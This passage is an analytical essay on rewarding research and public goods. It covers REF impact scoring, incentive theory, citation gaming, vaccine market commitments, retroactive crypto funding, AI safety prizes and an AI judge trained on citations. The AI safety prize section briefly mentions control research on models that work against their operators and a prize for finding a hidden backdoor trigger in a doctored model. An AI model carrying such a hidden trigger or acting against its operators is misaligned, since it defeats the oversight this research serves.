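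Panels do not seem to have rewarded only commercial benefits, as many academics had feared before the first exercise. Terämä, Smallman and colleagues, in *Beyond Academia*, used text mining on the 2014 case studies and found claims ranging from commercial products to cultural events, with no evidence that panels scored one kind more highly than another. An analysis of the 2021 case studies that UKRI published sorted the claims into 79 topics. NCCPE, a British centre for public engagement, found that around half of the case studies in previous exercises featured engagement with the public. King's College London and Digital Science's *The nature, scale and beneficiaries of research impact* (2015) found the figures in the case studies so varied and inconsistent that reliable impact metrics seemed unlikely.

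Universities may embellish the benefits they claim. Bella Reichard, Mark Reed and colleagues (2020) compared high-scoring and low-scoring case studies from 2014. The high-scoring ones told a simpler story of cause and effect and expressed less uncertainty than academic writing usually does. Panels may reward confident prose, or a clear benefit may be easier to describe clearly. Ken Hyland and Kevin Jiang (2023) looked for promotional language in 800 case studies and found most of it in physics and chemistry, where practical value was hardest to see. Neither study checked the claims against what had happened, so the rate of outright exaggeration is unknown.

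The demand for outside evidence favours benefits that leave documents behind. Trisha Greenhalgh and Nick Fahy (2015) read all 162 case studies that universities had submitted in public health, health services and primary care in 2014. Universities said their research had influenced a guideline in 122 of them, but claimed better health for patients in only 44 and fewer deaths in only 25. A guideline has a date and a reference list, but showing that it helped patients live longer takes another study. If a researcher privately talks a minister out of a bad policy, the rules allow the university to claim the harm avoided, but there may be nobody willing to confirm the conversation, so a university choosing three examples has good reason to leave that one out.

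### Promises instead of results

The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which paid for Brock's work in Yellowstone, judges social benefit before the research begins. Since 1997 its reviewers have assessed each proposal for intellectual merit and for "broader impacts", meaning its potential to benefit society. Applicants can promise useful technology or better policy, but also teaching, public lectures or training for students. The NSF sets no fixed weight for the criterion. It asks applicants who have held a recent grant to describe what that grant achieved, so breaking earlier promises may hurt an applicant's chances.

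Researchers can easily promise benefits to society. Melanie Roberts (2009) read summaries of NSF-funded projects and found that 43 percent of the researchers mentioned such benefits. Those who did were no more likely than the others to say they would take their results to people who could use them. Until 2020, British research councils required a statement of likely impact with each grant application. Jennifer Chubb and Richard Watermeyer (2017) interviewed academics in Britain and Australia about such statements, and some admitted to exaggerating or making things up.

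The American approach suits basic research better in one respect, because applicants can promise things within their control. In 1966 Brock could honestly have promised to train an undergraduate, since Freeze was one, but he could not have promised that his work would lead to PCR. The REF would have paid nothing for the training but might have paid for PCR if the benefits had come in time. A funder that wants both training and large benefits could ask for modest promises at the start and pay for the large benefits later, though the researchers may have left the university by the time it is paid.

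### Why a stronger reward can do harm

Raising social benefit from a quarter of the score to half would not necessarily make universities care twice as much about it. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained why strong rewards can backfire when a job has several parts and an employer can measure only some of them. In one of their examples, a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores will spend more time on what the test covers and less on encouraging curiosity or teaching clear writing. The best reward may therefore be weak, and in some cases the employer should pay a fixed salary.

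Suppose a researcher divides effort between writing papers, *m*, and checking results, *u*. The university can count papers but cannot observe the checking. The researcher gets satisfaction worth 2 from each unit of either task, and the effort costs

(*m*² + *mu* + *u*²) / 6.

The middle term makes each task more tiring the more the researcher does of the other. If the university adds a bonus of *b* for each unit of writing, the researcher does best by choosing

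*m* = 4 + 4*b* and *u* = 4 − 2*b*.

Papers are useful only if they are reliable, so let the value to the public be *m* × *u*.

| Bonus per unit of writing | Writing | Checking | Value to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 3 | 18 |
| 1 | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| 2 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

A small bonus helps because the researcher works harder overall and gives up only a little checking. Doubling the bonus cancels the gain. At a bonus of 2, the university gets three times as many papers as with no bonus, but none of them is reliable. An administrator who saw only the second column would think that each increase had worked. If the university could measure checking as well, a bonus of 0.5 for both tasks would lead the researcher to do 5 units of each, worth 25 to the public.

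The case for weak rewards depends on researchers being willing to check results without being paid for it. If none were, removing the bonus would leave the university with fewer papers, and they would be just as unreliable. Scientists do seem to care about things besides money, but how much they care presumably varies a great deal between people. Holmström and Milgrom's other remedy was to separate the tasks. A university could pay one group by output for routine measurements and pay another a salary for work that is hard to measure, so that neither group has to neglect one task to be paid for the other.

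The REF reduces the problem in two ways. It scores the research as well as its benefits, and it pays the university, so individual researchers are rewarded only if the university passes the reward on through promotion or time for research. Terämä and colleagues found that impact scores tended to be higher where research quality scores were higher, which is somewhat reassuring, but strong departments may do well at both. The comparison does not show what the same researchers would have done without impact scores, and it leaves out teaching, reviewing and helping colleagues, which neither score measures directly.

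### Payment by the paper

Australia came close to running the experiment in the table in the 1990s, when its government began to distribute some university funding by the number of publications, with little regard for their quality. Linda Butler (2003) found that Australia's share of the papers in a major international index had risen by about 25 percent in a decade, with much of the growth in journals that other scientists seldom cited. Over a similar period, Australia fell from sixth to tenth among eleven rich countries in citations per paper. Butler blamed funding by publication count, both in the national formula and within universities.

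The timing does not fit that explanation well, because Australia had already reached tenth place by 1993, around the time the national formula began to count publications. Peter van den Besselaar, Ulf Heyman and Ulf Sandström (2017) re-examined the case and concluded that citation impact had improved after the formula took effect, though other researchers disputed their analysis. The rise in the number of papers fits the theory well, but the evidence that quality fell is much weaker than the case's reputation suggests.

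Chinese universities offered stronger rewards and paid them to individuals. Wei Quan, Bikun Chen and Fei Shu (2017) collected the bonus policies of 100 universities and found payments from $30 to $165,000 for a single paper. By 2016, a paper in *Nature* or *Science* earned its first author almost $44,000 on average, several times a typical professor's annual salary. Universities usually set the bonus according to the journal, so they were paying for publication in a well-known journal rather than for any particular finding.

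Large bonuses seem to have increased submissions more reliably than publications. Chiara Franzoni, Giuseppe Scellato and Paula Stephan (2011) compared countries' submissions to *Science* before and after changes in how researchers were rewarded. Cash bonuses were associated with 46 percent more submissions but no matching rise in published papers. Each additional weak submission also took up reviewers' time, which the universities offering the bonuses did not have to pay for. Changes that linked publication to careers or institutional funding had better results, possibly because promotion committees look at more than one paper.

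In February 2020 the Chinese government told universities to stop paying cash for individual papers and to judge researchers on a small number of representative works. This follows the theory closely, since it weakens the reward for the measured task and asks evaluators to look at quality. Its success depends on whether committees read the chosen papers, because checking only which journals published them would restore most of the old incentive, even without the cash.

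### Bought citations and borrowed affiliations

Counting citations instead of papers makes gaming only slightly harder. Hazem Ibrahim, Yasir Zaki and colleagues at New York University Abu Dhabi invented a scientist, posted computer-generated papers under the false name, and bought 50 citations from a vendor for $300. The citations appeared on the invented scientist's Google Scholar profile. Real researchers can raise their citation counts for free by agreeing to cite one another.

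Citation rankings are easiest to distort in small fields, where a few dozen citations can put a paper in the top 1 percent. Domingo Docampo, a mathematician at the University of Vigo, counted such papers in mathematics. The University of California, Los Angeles, had the most in 2008–2010, with 28. In 2021–2023, China Medical University in Taiwan had the most, with 95, although it had no mathematics department. Clarivate, which publishes an influential annual list of highly cited researchers, dropped mathematics from the list in 2023.

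Universities can also improve their rankings by paying prominent scientists to list them as an affiliation. *Science* reported in 2011 that King Abdulaziz University in Saudi Arabia was offering prominent foreign scientists about $72,000 a year for part-time posts and asking them to name the university on the highly cited list. University rankings use that list, so the added affiliation could move a university up without any new research. Some of these scientists did real work in Saudi Arabia, which makes it hard to write a rule that forbids only the sham posts. In Spain, the University of Córdoba suspended the chemist Rafael Luque for 13 years without pay because he had worked for universities abroad while holding a full-time post.

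Clarivate now looks for unusual patterns of citation and authorship, and it excluded more than 2,000 candidates from its 2024 list. Since 2025 it has also ignored citations to and from retracted papers when calculating journals' scores. These checks catch crude schemes. Like limits on submissions to a contest leaderboard, they make the measure harder to game but don't remove the incentive to do so. Researchers who cite one another slightly more than they should would probably look the same as a group that works on the same subject.

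### Software that everyone uses

Open-source software, which anyone may use and change for free, benefits a huge number of people, most of whom do not know it exists. Volunteers maintain much of it. Osborne, Sharratt and colleagues (2024), in *A Toolkit for Measuring the Impacts of Public Funding*, cite an estimate that the supply of this software is worth $4.15 billion, roughly the cost of writing the code once, and the demand for it $8.8 trillion, which is what companies would spend if each had to write its own. The second figure is surely too high, since many companies would share the work or buy a commercial product, but even a hundredth of it would be more than twenty times the cost of writing the code.

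Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund has paid €39 million for work on more than 110 open-source projects since 2022. To find out what the money changed, *Measuring the Invisible* (Domenech Burin, 2026) compares 12 code repositories with 62 unfunded ones that had similar numbers of users and dependent programs. The 12 belong to four early recipients, including curl, a data-transfer tool with more than twenty billion installations.

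No single unfunded project is similar enough to curl to show what would have happened to curl without the money. Domenech Burin therefore used a statistical method called generalised synthetic control. It identifies trends that the unfunded repositories share, measures how strongly each funded repository followed those trends before its contract, and uses this to project how that repository would have developed without funding. The estimated effect of funding is the difference between the projection and what happened.

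| Measure | Estimated effect | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| Saved changes to the code | +144% | 0.006 |
| Proposed changes | +138% | 0.04 |
| Accepted changes | +176% | 0.04 |
| New bug reports and requests | +249% | 0.0001 |
| Closed reports and requests | +127% | 0.16 |
| New releases of the software | −48% | 0.06 |
| Number of contributors | +3% | 0.93 |

A *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if funding had no effect. Domenech Burin treats the first four results as real and finds no significant effect on the last three. With only 12 repositories, that division is not very certain. The estimate for closed reports is large but uncertain, and the *p*-value for the fall in releases is just above the usual threshold of 0.05. After a strict correction for testing seven measures at once, only the results for saved changes and new reports would remain significant.

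The findings show most reliably that the people the fund hired to work on code did so, which is unsurprising. It is harder to say whether the software improved. New reports could mean that more people were using the software and taking an interest in it, or that the list of unsolved problems was growing. Domenech Burin (2026) points out in another paper, *Building a Method*, that fewer changes can mean a program needs less maintenance, and that more published security flaws can mean developers have become better at finding them. A successful project could therefore raise or lower several of these numbers.

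None of the seven measures records a benefit to users. Part of curl's contract was to deal with 122 known bugs. If one of those repairs prevented a serious security failure, billions of devices kept working as before and nobody had anything to report. The comparison is also uncertain, because the fund picks projects for reasons that the data may not capture. Shortlisted projects that narrowly missed funding would make a better comparison, but they had not agreed to the use of their data. Domenech Burin also works for the agency that runs the fund, though the two papers openly acknowledge these weaknesses.

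The agency chooses different measures for each contract. It turns the goal of the work into a question, then looks for numbers that help answer it, such as how quickly curl's developers close bug reports. It also interviews the developers, though they may be reluctant to criticise an organisation that pays them. The agency tells them that it is evaluating the fund and not their projects, so they have less reason to improve the numbers without improving the work. If it paid them for each saved change, a developer could earn more by splitting one repair into ten changes.

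## Does paying only after the benefits appear solve the problem?

The agency behind the Sovereign Tech Fund has to guess which software repairs will matter. A funder could avoid guessing by paying only after people have benefited, but it would still need a way to measure the benefit. The people doing the work would also need money in the meantime and a reason to believe that the payment will come. Some schemes measure the benefit by what users buy or what rival firms would bid, and others ask a jury to judge it afterward.

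### Paying for each dose

In 2007 the World Health Organization (WHO) estimated that pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis, killed more than 700,000 children under five in developing countries each year. A vaccine had been on sale since 2000, at a price that poor countries could not afford. That year Canada, Italy, Norway, Russia, the United Kingdom and the Gates Foundation pledged the $1.5 billion for the pilot advance market commitment, which Gavi, an international alliance that pays for vaccines in poor countries, launched in 2009. It worked as follows:

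1. The WHO set the criteria for an acceptable vaccine, and an independent committee decided which vaccines met them.
2. A manufacturer signed a contract to supply a fixed number of doses a year for ten years, at no more than $3.50 each.
3. Gavi expected to need 200 million doses a year. A firm that promised 15 percent of them could collect up to 15 percent of the $1.5 billion.
4. The firm collected this subsidy as an extra $3.50 per dose. It therefore earned $7 a dose until its share ran out, and $3.50 afterwards.
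5. Each country decided whether to order the vaccine and paid part of the price, which for the poorest was 20 cents a dose.

In 2010, GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) and Pfizer each promised to supply 30 million doses a year, which entitled each to $225 million. That was enough to cover the extra payment on about 64 million doses, a little over a fifth of the total each had promised.

Snyder, Begor and Berndt (2011), in *Economic Perspectives On The Advance Market Commitment For Pneumococcal Vaccines*, modelled a single profit-seeking supplier with and without the third step, which ties the subsidy to the size of the promise. The firm supplied all 200 million doses a year with that link but only 55 million without it, because a small factory would cost much less to build and would eventually collect the same subsidy.

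Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020) report in *Advance Market Commitments* that the vaccine reached nearly half of the children in the 73 eligible countries by 2018 and saved an estimated 700,000 lives. At the initial prices, each year of healthy life gained cost about $83. But the three economists, who had helped to design the scheme, admit that "we lack a valid counterfactual". The vaccine was clearly worth buying, but Gavi might have bought it almost as quickly without the commitment.

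The best available comparison is with the rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi bought over a similar period without a commitment. In Gavi's countries, pneumococcal vaccine coverage caught up with the world average almost five years faster than rotavirus coverage did. If it had risen only as fast as rotavirus coverage, 67 million fewer children would have received the pneumococcal vaccine. But the two vaccines differed in other ways. Gavi's *Pneumococcal AMC outcomes and impact evaluation* lists several things that helped the pneumococcal vaccine, including a strong WHO recommendation that came before the commitment. *Unjournal Evals*, an outside review of the paper by Kremer and colleagues, recommends further robustness checks on the estimates.

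The scheme did not show that such a promise leads firms to invent anything. Both firms' vaccines were already in late-stage trials, and Gavi's final evaluation found no evidence that the commitment had sped up the development of new ones. *How effective are prizes at spurring innovation* reports that, as of 2022, advance market commitments in general had not yet been tested on whether they lead firms to invent.

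Critics also think the donors overpaid. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières complains in *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment* (2020) that Pfizer and GSK received 82 percent of the fund, and that the designers agreed to a price without knowing enough about the firms' costs. Kremer and colleagues answer that offering slightly too much wastes some money, while offering slightly too little could mean no vaccine at all. They calculate that if the savings could have bought a year of healthy life elsewhere for $1,638, offering $2 instead of $3.50 made sense only if the risk of the firms refusing was below 1.5 percent. If a year of healthy life cost $150 elsewhere, the lower price made sense at any risk up to 25 percent. The case for paying $3.50 therefore depends heavily on what else the donors could have done with the money. Kremer and colleagues accept that at least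 one of the firms would probably have taken less, since both continued to supply at $2.90.

Users revealed less about the vaccine's value than the scheme's name suggests. A health ministry that pays 20 cents for a dose shows only that it thinks the dose is worth at least 20 cents. The donors' belief that a dose was worth $7 came from medical research. The small payment is still useful because it lets countries turn down a product they don't want, especially one that is many years away. If someone eradicates malarial mosquitoes before a promised malaria vaccine is ready, countries will not order the vaccine, and the donors will owe nothing.

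That veto puts risk on the manufacturer. Snyder and colleagues point out that the firms had to supply whatever Gavi ordered, up to the agreed limit, while Gavi could order less. UNICEF, which bought the doses for Gavi, reduced this risk by guaranteeing to buy a fifth of GSK's promised supply in the first year and smaller shares in the next two.

The donors' later behaviour may make it harder to find suppliers for another commitment. In June 2020 the Serum Institute of India agreed to supply a new vaccine at $2 a dose, 43 percent below the original price (Gavi, 2020). *Billion-dollar pneumonia vaccine fund closes after first non-Western firm wins tender* (Usher, 2020) reports that the donors withdrew the remaining money two days later and moved it to COVID-19 vaccines. The Serum Institute was due to receive $75 million, or 5 percent of the fund. The donors had an urgent reason, but other firms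 considering a cheaper product may wonder whether any subsidy will be left by the time they have developed it.

### Buying patents at auction

The vaccine's donors had to set a price without knowing the firms' costs. In *Patent Buyouts*, Kremer (1998) had earlier proposed using bids from an inventor's competitors to set a price. The inventor puts a patent up for auction, and other firms submit sealed bids based on what owning it would be worth to them. The government estimates the patent's value from these bids and offers the inventor that amount multiplied by a fixed number. If the inventor accepts, the government usually lets everyone use the invention for free. In a small share of cases, chosen at random, it sells the patent to the highest bidder instead, because bidders would otherwise have no reason to bid carefully.

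Under Kremer's scheme, the government would pay a multiple of a patent's private value, because an invention is usually worth more to society than to its owner. Kremer estimates from studies of the returns to research that the government should pay at least twice the private value, and perhaps more than three times. The scheme would also remove the high prices that patents allow. An inventor who dislikes the offer can keep the patent.

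Collusion is the main weakness. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a patent is worth $100 million to a private owner, the multiple is two and the government sells one patent in ten. Honest bids would earn the inventor $200 million. If the inventor bribes the bidders to offer $200 million each, the government pays $400 million. The winning bidder has a one-in-ten chance of overpaying by $100 million for the patent, an expected loss of $10 million, which the inventor can easily cover from the extra $200 million.

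Kremer suggests basing the price on the third-highest bid, so that an inventor would have to bribe three firms. The government could also make suspected cheats buy the patent at the price they bid, or cap its offer according to the product's sales. Such a cap gives the inventor a reason to inflate sales, for instance by offering hospitals discounts on other drugs. *Market Outcomes and Dynamic Patent Buyouts* allows for this kind of manipulation in a theoretical model and finds that buyouts can still work.

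Inventors could also gain by splitting an invention in two, as contributors can under the Shapley value. Suppose two patents are worth $100 million together but only $10 million each alone. Once one is free for everyone to use, the other adds $90 million. Bidders who expect this would offer about $90 million for each, and the government would pay $360 million for a pair worth $200 million to society. Kremer therefore proposes that the government buy such patents only as a set.

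Governments have bought patents before, though without auctions. In 1839 the French government bought Louis Daguerre's photographic process for pensions of 6,000 francs a year for him and 4,000 for his partner, and made it free to use almost everywhere except England. Photographers quickly adopted and improved it. In 1802 South Carolina agreed to pay Eli Whitney $50,000 for the rights in the state to his cotton gin, a machine that separates cotton fibre from seeds. A year later it stopped paying, sued him to recover what he had received and had him arrested. The next legislature reversed the decision. Kremer concludes that governments are more likely to cheat inventors than to overpay them, though two cases are weak evidence.

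Even an honest auction measures only what a private owner could earn. If Brock had auctioned the rights to his hot-spring bacterium in 1970, he would probably have received no bids, and a reward set as a multiple of the bids would then have been zero. The method suits drugs, for which Kremer mainly intended it, because bidders can learn a good deal about a drug from its trials before they bid.

### Optimism's voters

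Free software has no sales and usually no patent worth auctioning, so a funder who wants to pay for its past benefits has to rely on someone's opinion of them. Optimism is a network that handles transactions for the blockchain Ethereum more cheaply. The organisation behind it has set aside some of its digital currency, OP, for projects that have already helped Optimism or Ethereum. In *Review of Optimism retro funding round 1* (2021), Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin called Optimism's 2021 trial of such funding the first major experiment of its kind.

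In each round, projects apply and describe what they have achieved. Selected voters, known as badgeholders, then say how much each project deserves, and a formula turns their votes into payments. The organisers have changed the formula every time.

| Round | Voters | Total paid | Projects paid | How votes became money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | $1 million | 58 | The square root of each voter's allocation, added up |
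| 2 | 69 | 10 million OP | 195 | The average allocation |
| 3 | 146 | 30 million OP, about $90 million | 501 | The median allocation, if enough voters supported the project |
| 4 | 108 | 8 million OP* | 229* | The median, with a maximum for any one project |

\* From a simplified version of the voting data.

The square root in the first round favoured projects with broad support, because four voters giving 25 tokens each counted for twice as much as one voter giving 100. The median limits enthusiasts even more. If three voters give a project 0, 10 and 80 tokens, the average is 30 but the median is 10. This protects the fund from a voter who wants to help a friend, but it also gives little weight to the only voter who understands why an obscure project mattered, which is a serious drawback in a scheme meant to reward neglected work.

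By the third round, voters had too much to read. Optimism received 1,594 applications, and more than 640 projects reached the ballot. A voter who spent ten minutes on each project would have needed over 100 hours. *Opening the RetroPGF ballot box* (2024) analyses the 21,813 votes cast, about 34 per project. A typical voter judged less than a quarter of the list. Gitcoin, another organisation that funds open-source software, concluded that there were too many projects to evaluate thoroughly and that some applicants had designed their profiles to attract votes instead of showing real impact.

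Voters' predictable errors do more harm than their random ones. The law professor Michael Abramowicz argues that a prize system can work even with poor judges, as long as nobody can predict their biases. Random mistakes make payment riskier, but developers still have the same reason to do useful work. If voters reliably prefer projects they have heard of, however, developers will spend more on publicity. Voters with too little time to read probably make both kinds of error.

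*A Social Choice Analysis of Optimism's Retroactive Project Funding* (Briman, Talmon and colleagues, 2025) found that a voter could sometimes gain by lying under each of the four voting formulas it examined. In one example, two voters divide money between two projects by averaging their votes. The first voter wants 75 percent to go to the first project and 25 percent to the second, while the second voter wants everything to go to the second project. If both vote honestly, the first project gets 37.5 percent. If the first voter pretends to want 100 percent for the first project, it gets 50 percent, which is closer to the 75 percent that voter actually wants.

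Briman and colleagues recommend a different formula, called the majoritarian phantom rule. It adds imaginary votes to the real ones, takes the median for each project and shifts the imaginary votes until the payments add up to the budget. With more than two projects, no voter can gain by lying. In tests, the rule also made bribing voters more expensive and reduced the influence of any one voter. But its advantage over the median formulas on other measures was small and often not statistically significant.

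The tests also measured how close each formula came to the "ground truth", and the manipulable formulas from the first two rounds did best. Each artificial voter's ballot was half a shared opinion and half an individual one, and Briman and colleagues counted the shared opinion as the truth. These conditions suit averaging, but, as with expert panels, no formula can correct a mistake that real voters share. A rule that stops voters lying about what they think a project achieved doesn't make their opinions more accurate.

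Developers also need to believe that there will be more rounds. Optimism's record is fairly good so far, as it has paid more than $100 million over four rounds. Nineteen projects applied in all of the first three rounds and received over 5 million OP in total, so some developers could treat the payments as recurring income. But Optimism funded those rounds entirely from its original stock of tokens and planned to add surplus revenue later. A developer who works for two years hoping to be paid in OP is also betting on its price.

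### Deep Funding

Deep Funding, which Buterin and others launched in late 2024, is meant to reduce the voters' workload. It starts from a map of the software Ethereum depends on, including the packages that software itself depends on. Each link in the map needs a weight, which is the share of one project's credit that should pass to another. There are tens of thousands of links, too many for any jury to weight. Competing models, which may be AI systems or simple formulas, generate proposed weights instead.

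Human jurors then answer a small sample of questions about which of two projects mattered more, and by how much. If a juror says that project A mattered *r* times as much as project B, a model that gave them weights *a* and *b* receives a penalty of

(ln(*a*/*b*) − ln *r*)².

If the juror thinks A mattered four times as much as B, a model that gave A 30 percent and B 10 percent gets a penalty of 0.08, while a model that gave them equal weights gets 1.9. The models with the lowest total penalties have the most influence on the final payments. One hundred projects form 4,950 possible pairs, but a few hundred answers can give model builders a reason to get every pair right, as long as they cannot predict which pairs the jury will see.

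The early contests have mainly compared how well models predict jurors' answers. That is a useful test of whether the method saves labour, but there is little public evidence so far that the resulting weights reflect what each project contributed. If jurors overrate famous projects, the winning model will reproduce that error across thousands of links that no juror examined. The jurors' task is also hard, because to judge whether a cryptography library mattered three times or ten times as much as a testing tool, they have to imagine Ethereum without each one.

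### Impact certificates and missing buyers

Retroactive funding pays too late for anyone who needs a salary now. In 2014 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed impact certificates as a solution. People who do something useful issue a certificate that represents the credit for it. An investor can buy it early, which pays for the work, and hope to sell it later to a philanthropist who wants to reward the benefit. Matuschak's *Retroactive public goods funding* describes a similar plan, in which the price of a project's tokens works as a prediction of what the final buyer, called a "results oracle", will pay.

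Investors can also bear the risk of failure better than researchers can. If each project has a 10 percent chance of success, a researcher who works on one project has a 90 percent chance of earning nothing. An investor with shares in 50 independent projects has only about a 0.5 percent chance that all of them will fail.

But the certificate is worth nothing unless somebody eventually buys it for the good it represents. Take a project that costs $50,000 and has a 10 percent chance of producing something for which a philanthropist would pay $1 million in five years. An investor who wants a return of 10 percent a year should pay up to $62,000 for the certificate, so the project goes ahead. If the investor thinks there is only a 50 percent chance that the philanthropist will still buy, the certificate is worth $31,000, which is less than the project costs, so it does not go ahead. Investors must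 be at least 81 percent sure that the philanthropist will buy for this project to be funded.

Investors have rarely had reason to be sure that someone will pay later. Christiano and the researcher Katja Grace bought some certificates themselves in a small trial in 2015. A later platform, Impact Markets, spent about two years trying to establish a larger market. Its founders could no longer find final buyers after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founders had been major donors, collapsed in November 2022. A philanthropist has little reason to promise large payments for past work when urgent projects need funding today, and a promise gives investors little assurance if no money has been set aside. Optimism could start more easily because it created its own currency and could reserve part of it for these payments.

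Certificates can also encourage reckless projects, because their price cannot fall below zero. A project that is equally likely to do $10 million of good or $20 million of harm does $5 million of harm on average. Yet an investor could value its certificate at $5 million, because the investor shares in the success and pays nothing for the damage. A final buyer could prevent this by paying for what a project could reasonably have been expected to achieve when it began, but the buyer would then have to reconstruct the forecast that retroactive funding was supposed to make unnecessary.

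### Prizes for AI safety

Christiano also helped run an early prize for AI safety research. In November 2017 he, Zvi Mowshowitz and Vladimir Slepnev announced the AI Alignment Prize, for work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They received more than 40 entries in two months and paid six winners a total of $15,000, three times what they planned. The prize ran for four rounds.

One reader objected when a 67-page paper won, because its authors had been working on it anyway. A funder of the prize replied that the long-term aim was for people who do good alignment work to have plenty of money. He also thought a rule against such papers would lead every winner to invent a story about how the prize had made the difference. This is a reasonable defence of paying for good work even if it would have been done without the prize, at least for small sums. A funder with a billion dollars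 to spend should care more about whether the money changes what people do.

*AI safety prizes*, by Oscar Delaney (2026), considers which kinds of safety work suit prizes. Delaney is most hopeful about hardware for checking how data centres use their chips, such as a device that would let a data centre run finished AI models but not train new ones. Engineers can specify such a device in detail, and a sponsor could promise to buy a certain number. Some research on AI control, which aims to contain models that may be working against their operators, could also have a clear target. A sponsor could reward anyone whose weak model catches a stronger one's harmful actions at a set rate within a set computing budget. In interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, the trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel offered $50,000 for finding the hidden trigger that makes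 a doctored model misbehave.

Delaney is more doubtful about prizes for alignment itself, because nobody can yet specify what a solution would look like. A panel could award billions of dollars once it agreed that the problem was solved, but he expects progress to come in many small steps that such a prize would not reward. He thinks policy research is a poor fit because its quality is subjective. Prizes can also discourage researchers from sharing early results, which is especially harmful in a young field. These judgements largely depend on how easy the work is to verify, so prizes would do least for the contributions that are hardest to judge.

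He also argues that donors whose investments are growing quickly should prefer to pay later. A donor who earns 25 percent a year can turn $1 million into about $3 million in five years. A reader of his essay pointed out that this helps only if the donor expects higher returns than the researcher. A researcher who discounts the future at 10 percent a year would accept $1.6 million in five years instead of $1 million now, so both sides could gain from waiting. A researcher who must borrow at 40 percent would need $5.4 million. Delaney suggests combining prizes with grants for researchers who cannot finance themselves, and holding the prize money in an institution very unlikely to go bankrupt. Holding the money safely matters particularly for donors whose wealth is in AI companies, since a fall in share prices could wipe out the prize just as researchers were finishing their work.

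Another reader of the essay proposed a "Rolling Hindsight" prize for whoever did most to make things go well. It would cover ten years of work, and ten successive juries would judge each year's work, the first one year later and the last ten years later. Each jury would award $10 million, which it could divide among several projects. The 100 prizes would total $1 billion. If the first year of work were 2027, payments would start in 2028, peak at $100 million in 2037 and end in 2046.

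Judging the same work repeatedly has advantages over a single award. Early prizes would give researchers money while they still needed it, and late ones would reward work whose value took years to appear. One bad jury could misdirect only a tenth of the money for each year of work. Funders could also see how often later juries disagreed with earlier ones, and so how long they need to wait. But later juries might defer to earlier ones, as prize committees may do when they honour people who have already won elsewhere. Withholding the earlier results from some juries could prevent this, though they would probably already know who had won for well-known work.

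Equal prizes would also favour work that looks good early. Suppose one project impresses the first three juries and then turns out to be useless, while another is ignored until the last three. Each wins $30 million if it doesn't have to share. To a researcher who discounts future money at 10 percent a year, the early prizes are worth about $25 million when the work is done and the late ones about $13 million. A sponsor could correct this by making each prize 10 percent larger than the one before, but that would leave less money for researchers in the first few years.

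The reader who proposed the scheme thought its success would depend almost entirely on choosing good juries and having them explain in advance what they would reward. Explaining this in advance is difficult when the final jury will not meet for almost twenty years. Precise criteria may be out of date by then, while vague ones leave researchers to guess what jurors they don't know will value. A respondent preferred to wait longer and let superintelligent AI systems award the money, but acknowledged this would tell people little about what to work on now.

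## Can AI judges learn from delayed signs of value?

Researchers have begun to train AI models to predict which work will prove valuable, using older papers whose later citations are already on record. A funder could get a prediction from such a model in seconds instead of waiting decades. An AI developer could also use it as a reward model to train another model to propose more promising research. Both uses depend on whether the AI judge has learned to recognize good science or only what gets cited.

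### A judge trained on citations

*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method called Reinforcement Learning from Community Feedback. It uses the citations scientists already give one another instead of asking people which answers they prefer. The team took 2.1 million papers from the preprint site arXiv, none later than 2024, and paired papers from the same narrow field and about the same date. They kept a pair only if the difference in citations was at least eight and at least 30 percent of the higher count. This left 720,341 pairs, 83 percent of them in physics.

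The judge receives the titles, abstracts and dates of both papers, writes out some reasoning and predicts which has more citations. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In the tests, Tong and colleagues presented every pair in both orders and gave credit only if the judge was right both times. A judge that guessed at random each time would score 25 percent, and one that always chose the first paper would score zero. The table shows the results for the larger of their two main models, which has 30 billion parameters.

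| Test | Pairs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test, same period and fields | 1,000 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Main test, after training on computer science only | 1,000 | 69.7% | 76.4% |
| Biology preprints | 160 | 65.0% | 70.6% |
| Reviewers' scores at the ICLR conference | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention, such as news and social media | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |

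The improvement in biology amounts to nine pairs. On the main test, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 81.6 percent without this training, so the trained judge's lead over it is only 11 pairs in 1,000 and could easily be due to chance. Some of the improvement may also come from steadier answers instead of better judgement. The smallest model rose from 5 to 62 percent, but its initial score was far below what random guessing would achieve, which suggests that it had been choosing largely by position.

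These pairs are also easier to judge than the choices funders find difficult. In the main test, the more-cited paper had at least twice as many citations as the other and at least 32 more. The ICLR test used papers from the top and bottom tenths of each year's scores. Human panels also do best when the gap in quality is wide.

### What has the judge learned?

Citations reflect fashion and status as well as merit. The judge never sees authors' names, but an abstract can still hint at their status, for example by describing experiments that only a rich laboratory could afford. Tong and colleagues therefore built two harder tests. One used 541 pairs in which both papers were linked to the same computer science professor, the same narrow field and the same three months. The other used 245 pairs with similar topics, as measured by a model that converts each title and abstract into numbers and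 compares them. Training still improved accuracy by 8.3 to 11.8 percentage points on these tests, so author, institution and broad topic cannot explain everything the judge learned.

Fame and fashion could still explain some of the result. One of two papers by the same professor may have a famous co-author, and one of two papers on similar topics may use a currently popular method. Tong and colleagues accept that their controls cannot remove every bias in citations. They did rule out the possibility that the judge remembered the papers from its original training. On 194 pairs that appeared after the underlying model's release, accuracy still rose from 69.6 to 81.4 percent.

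The tests provide much less evidence about delayed value. Tong and colleagues define a paper's impact as its expected citations over an unlimited future, but they counted the citations of the 2025 papers in July 2026, when the oldest were about 19 months old and the newest about seven. This short window may penalise novel work, as it may when human evaluators use one. Older papers in the training data had much longer to gather citations, but any sleeping beauty that had not yet been recognised counted as a loser. A judge trained on similar data from 1990 would probably have learned to pass over Hummers and Offeman's paper on graphite oxide. Nobody has tested whether the judge can recognise work that its own field neglected for decades.

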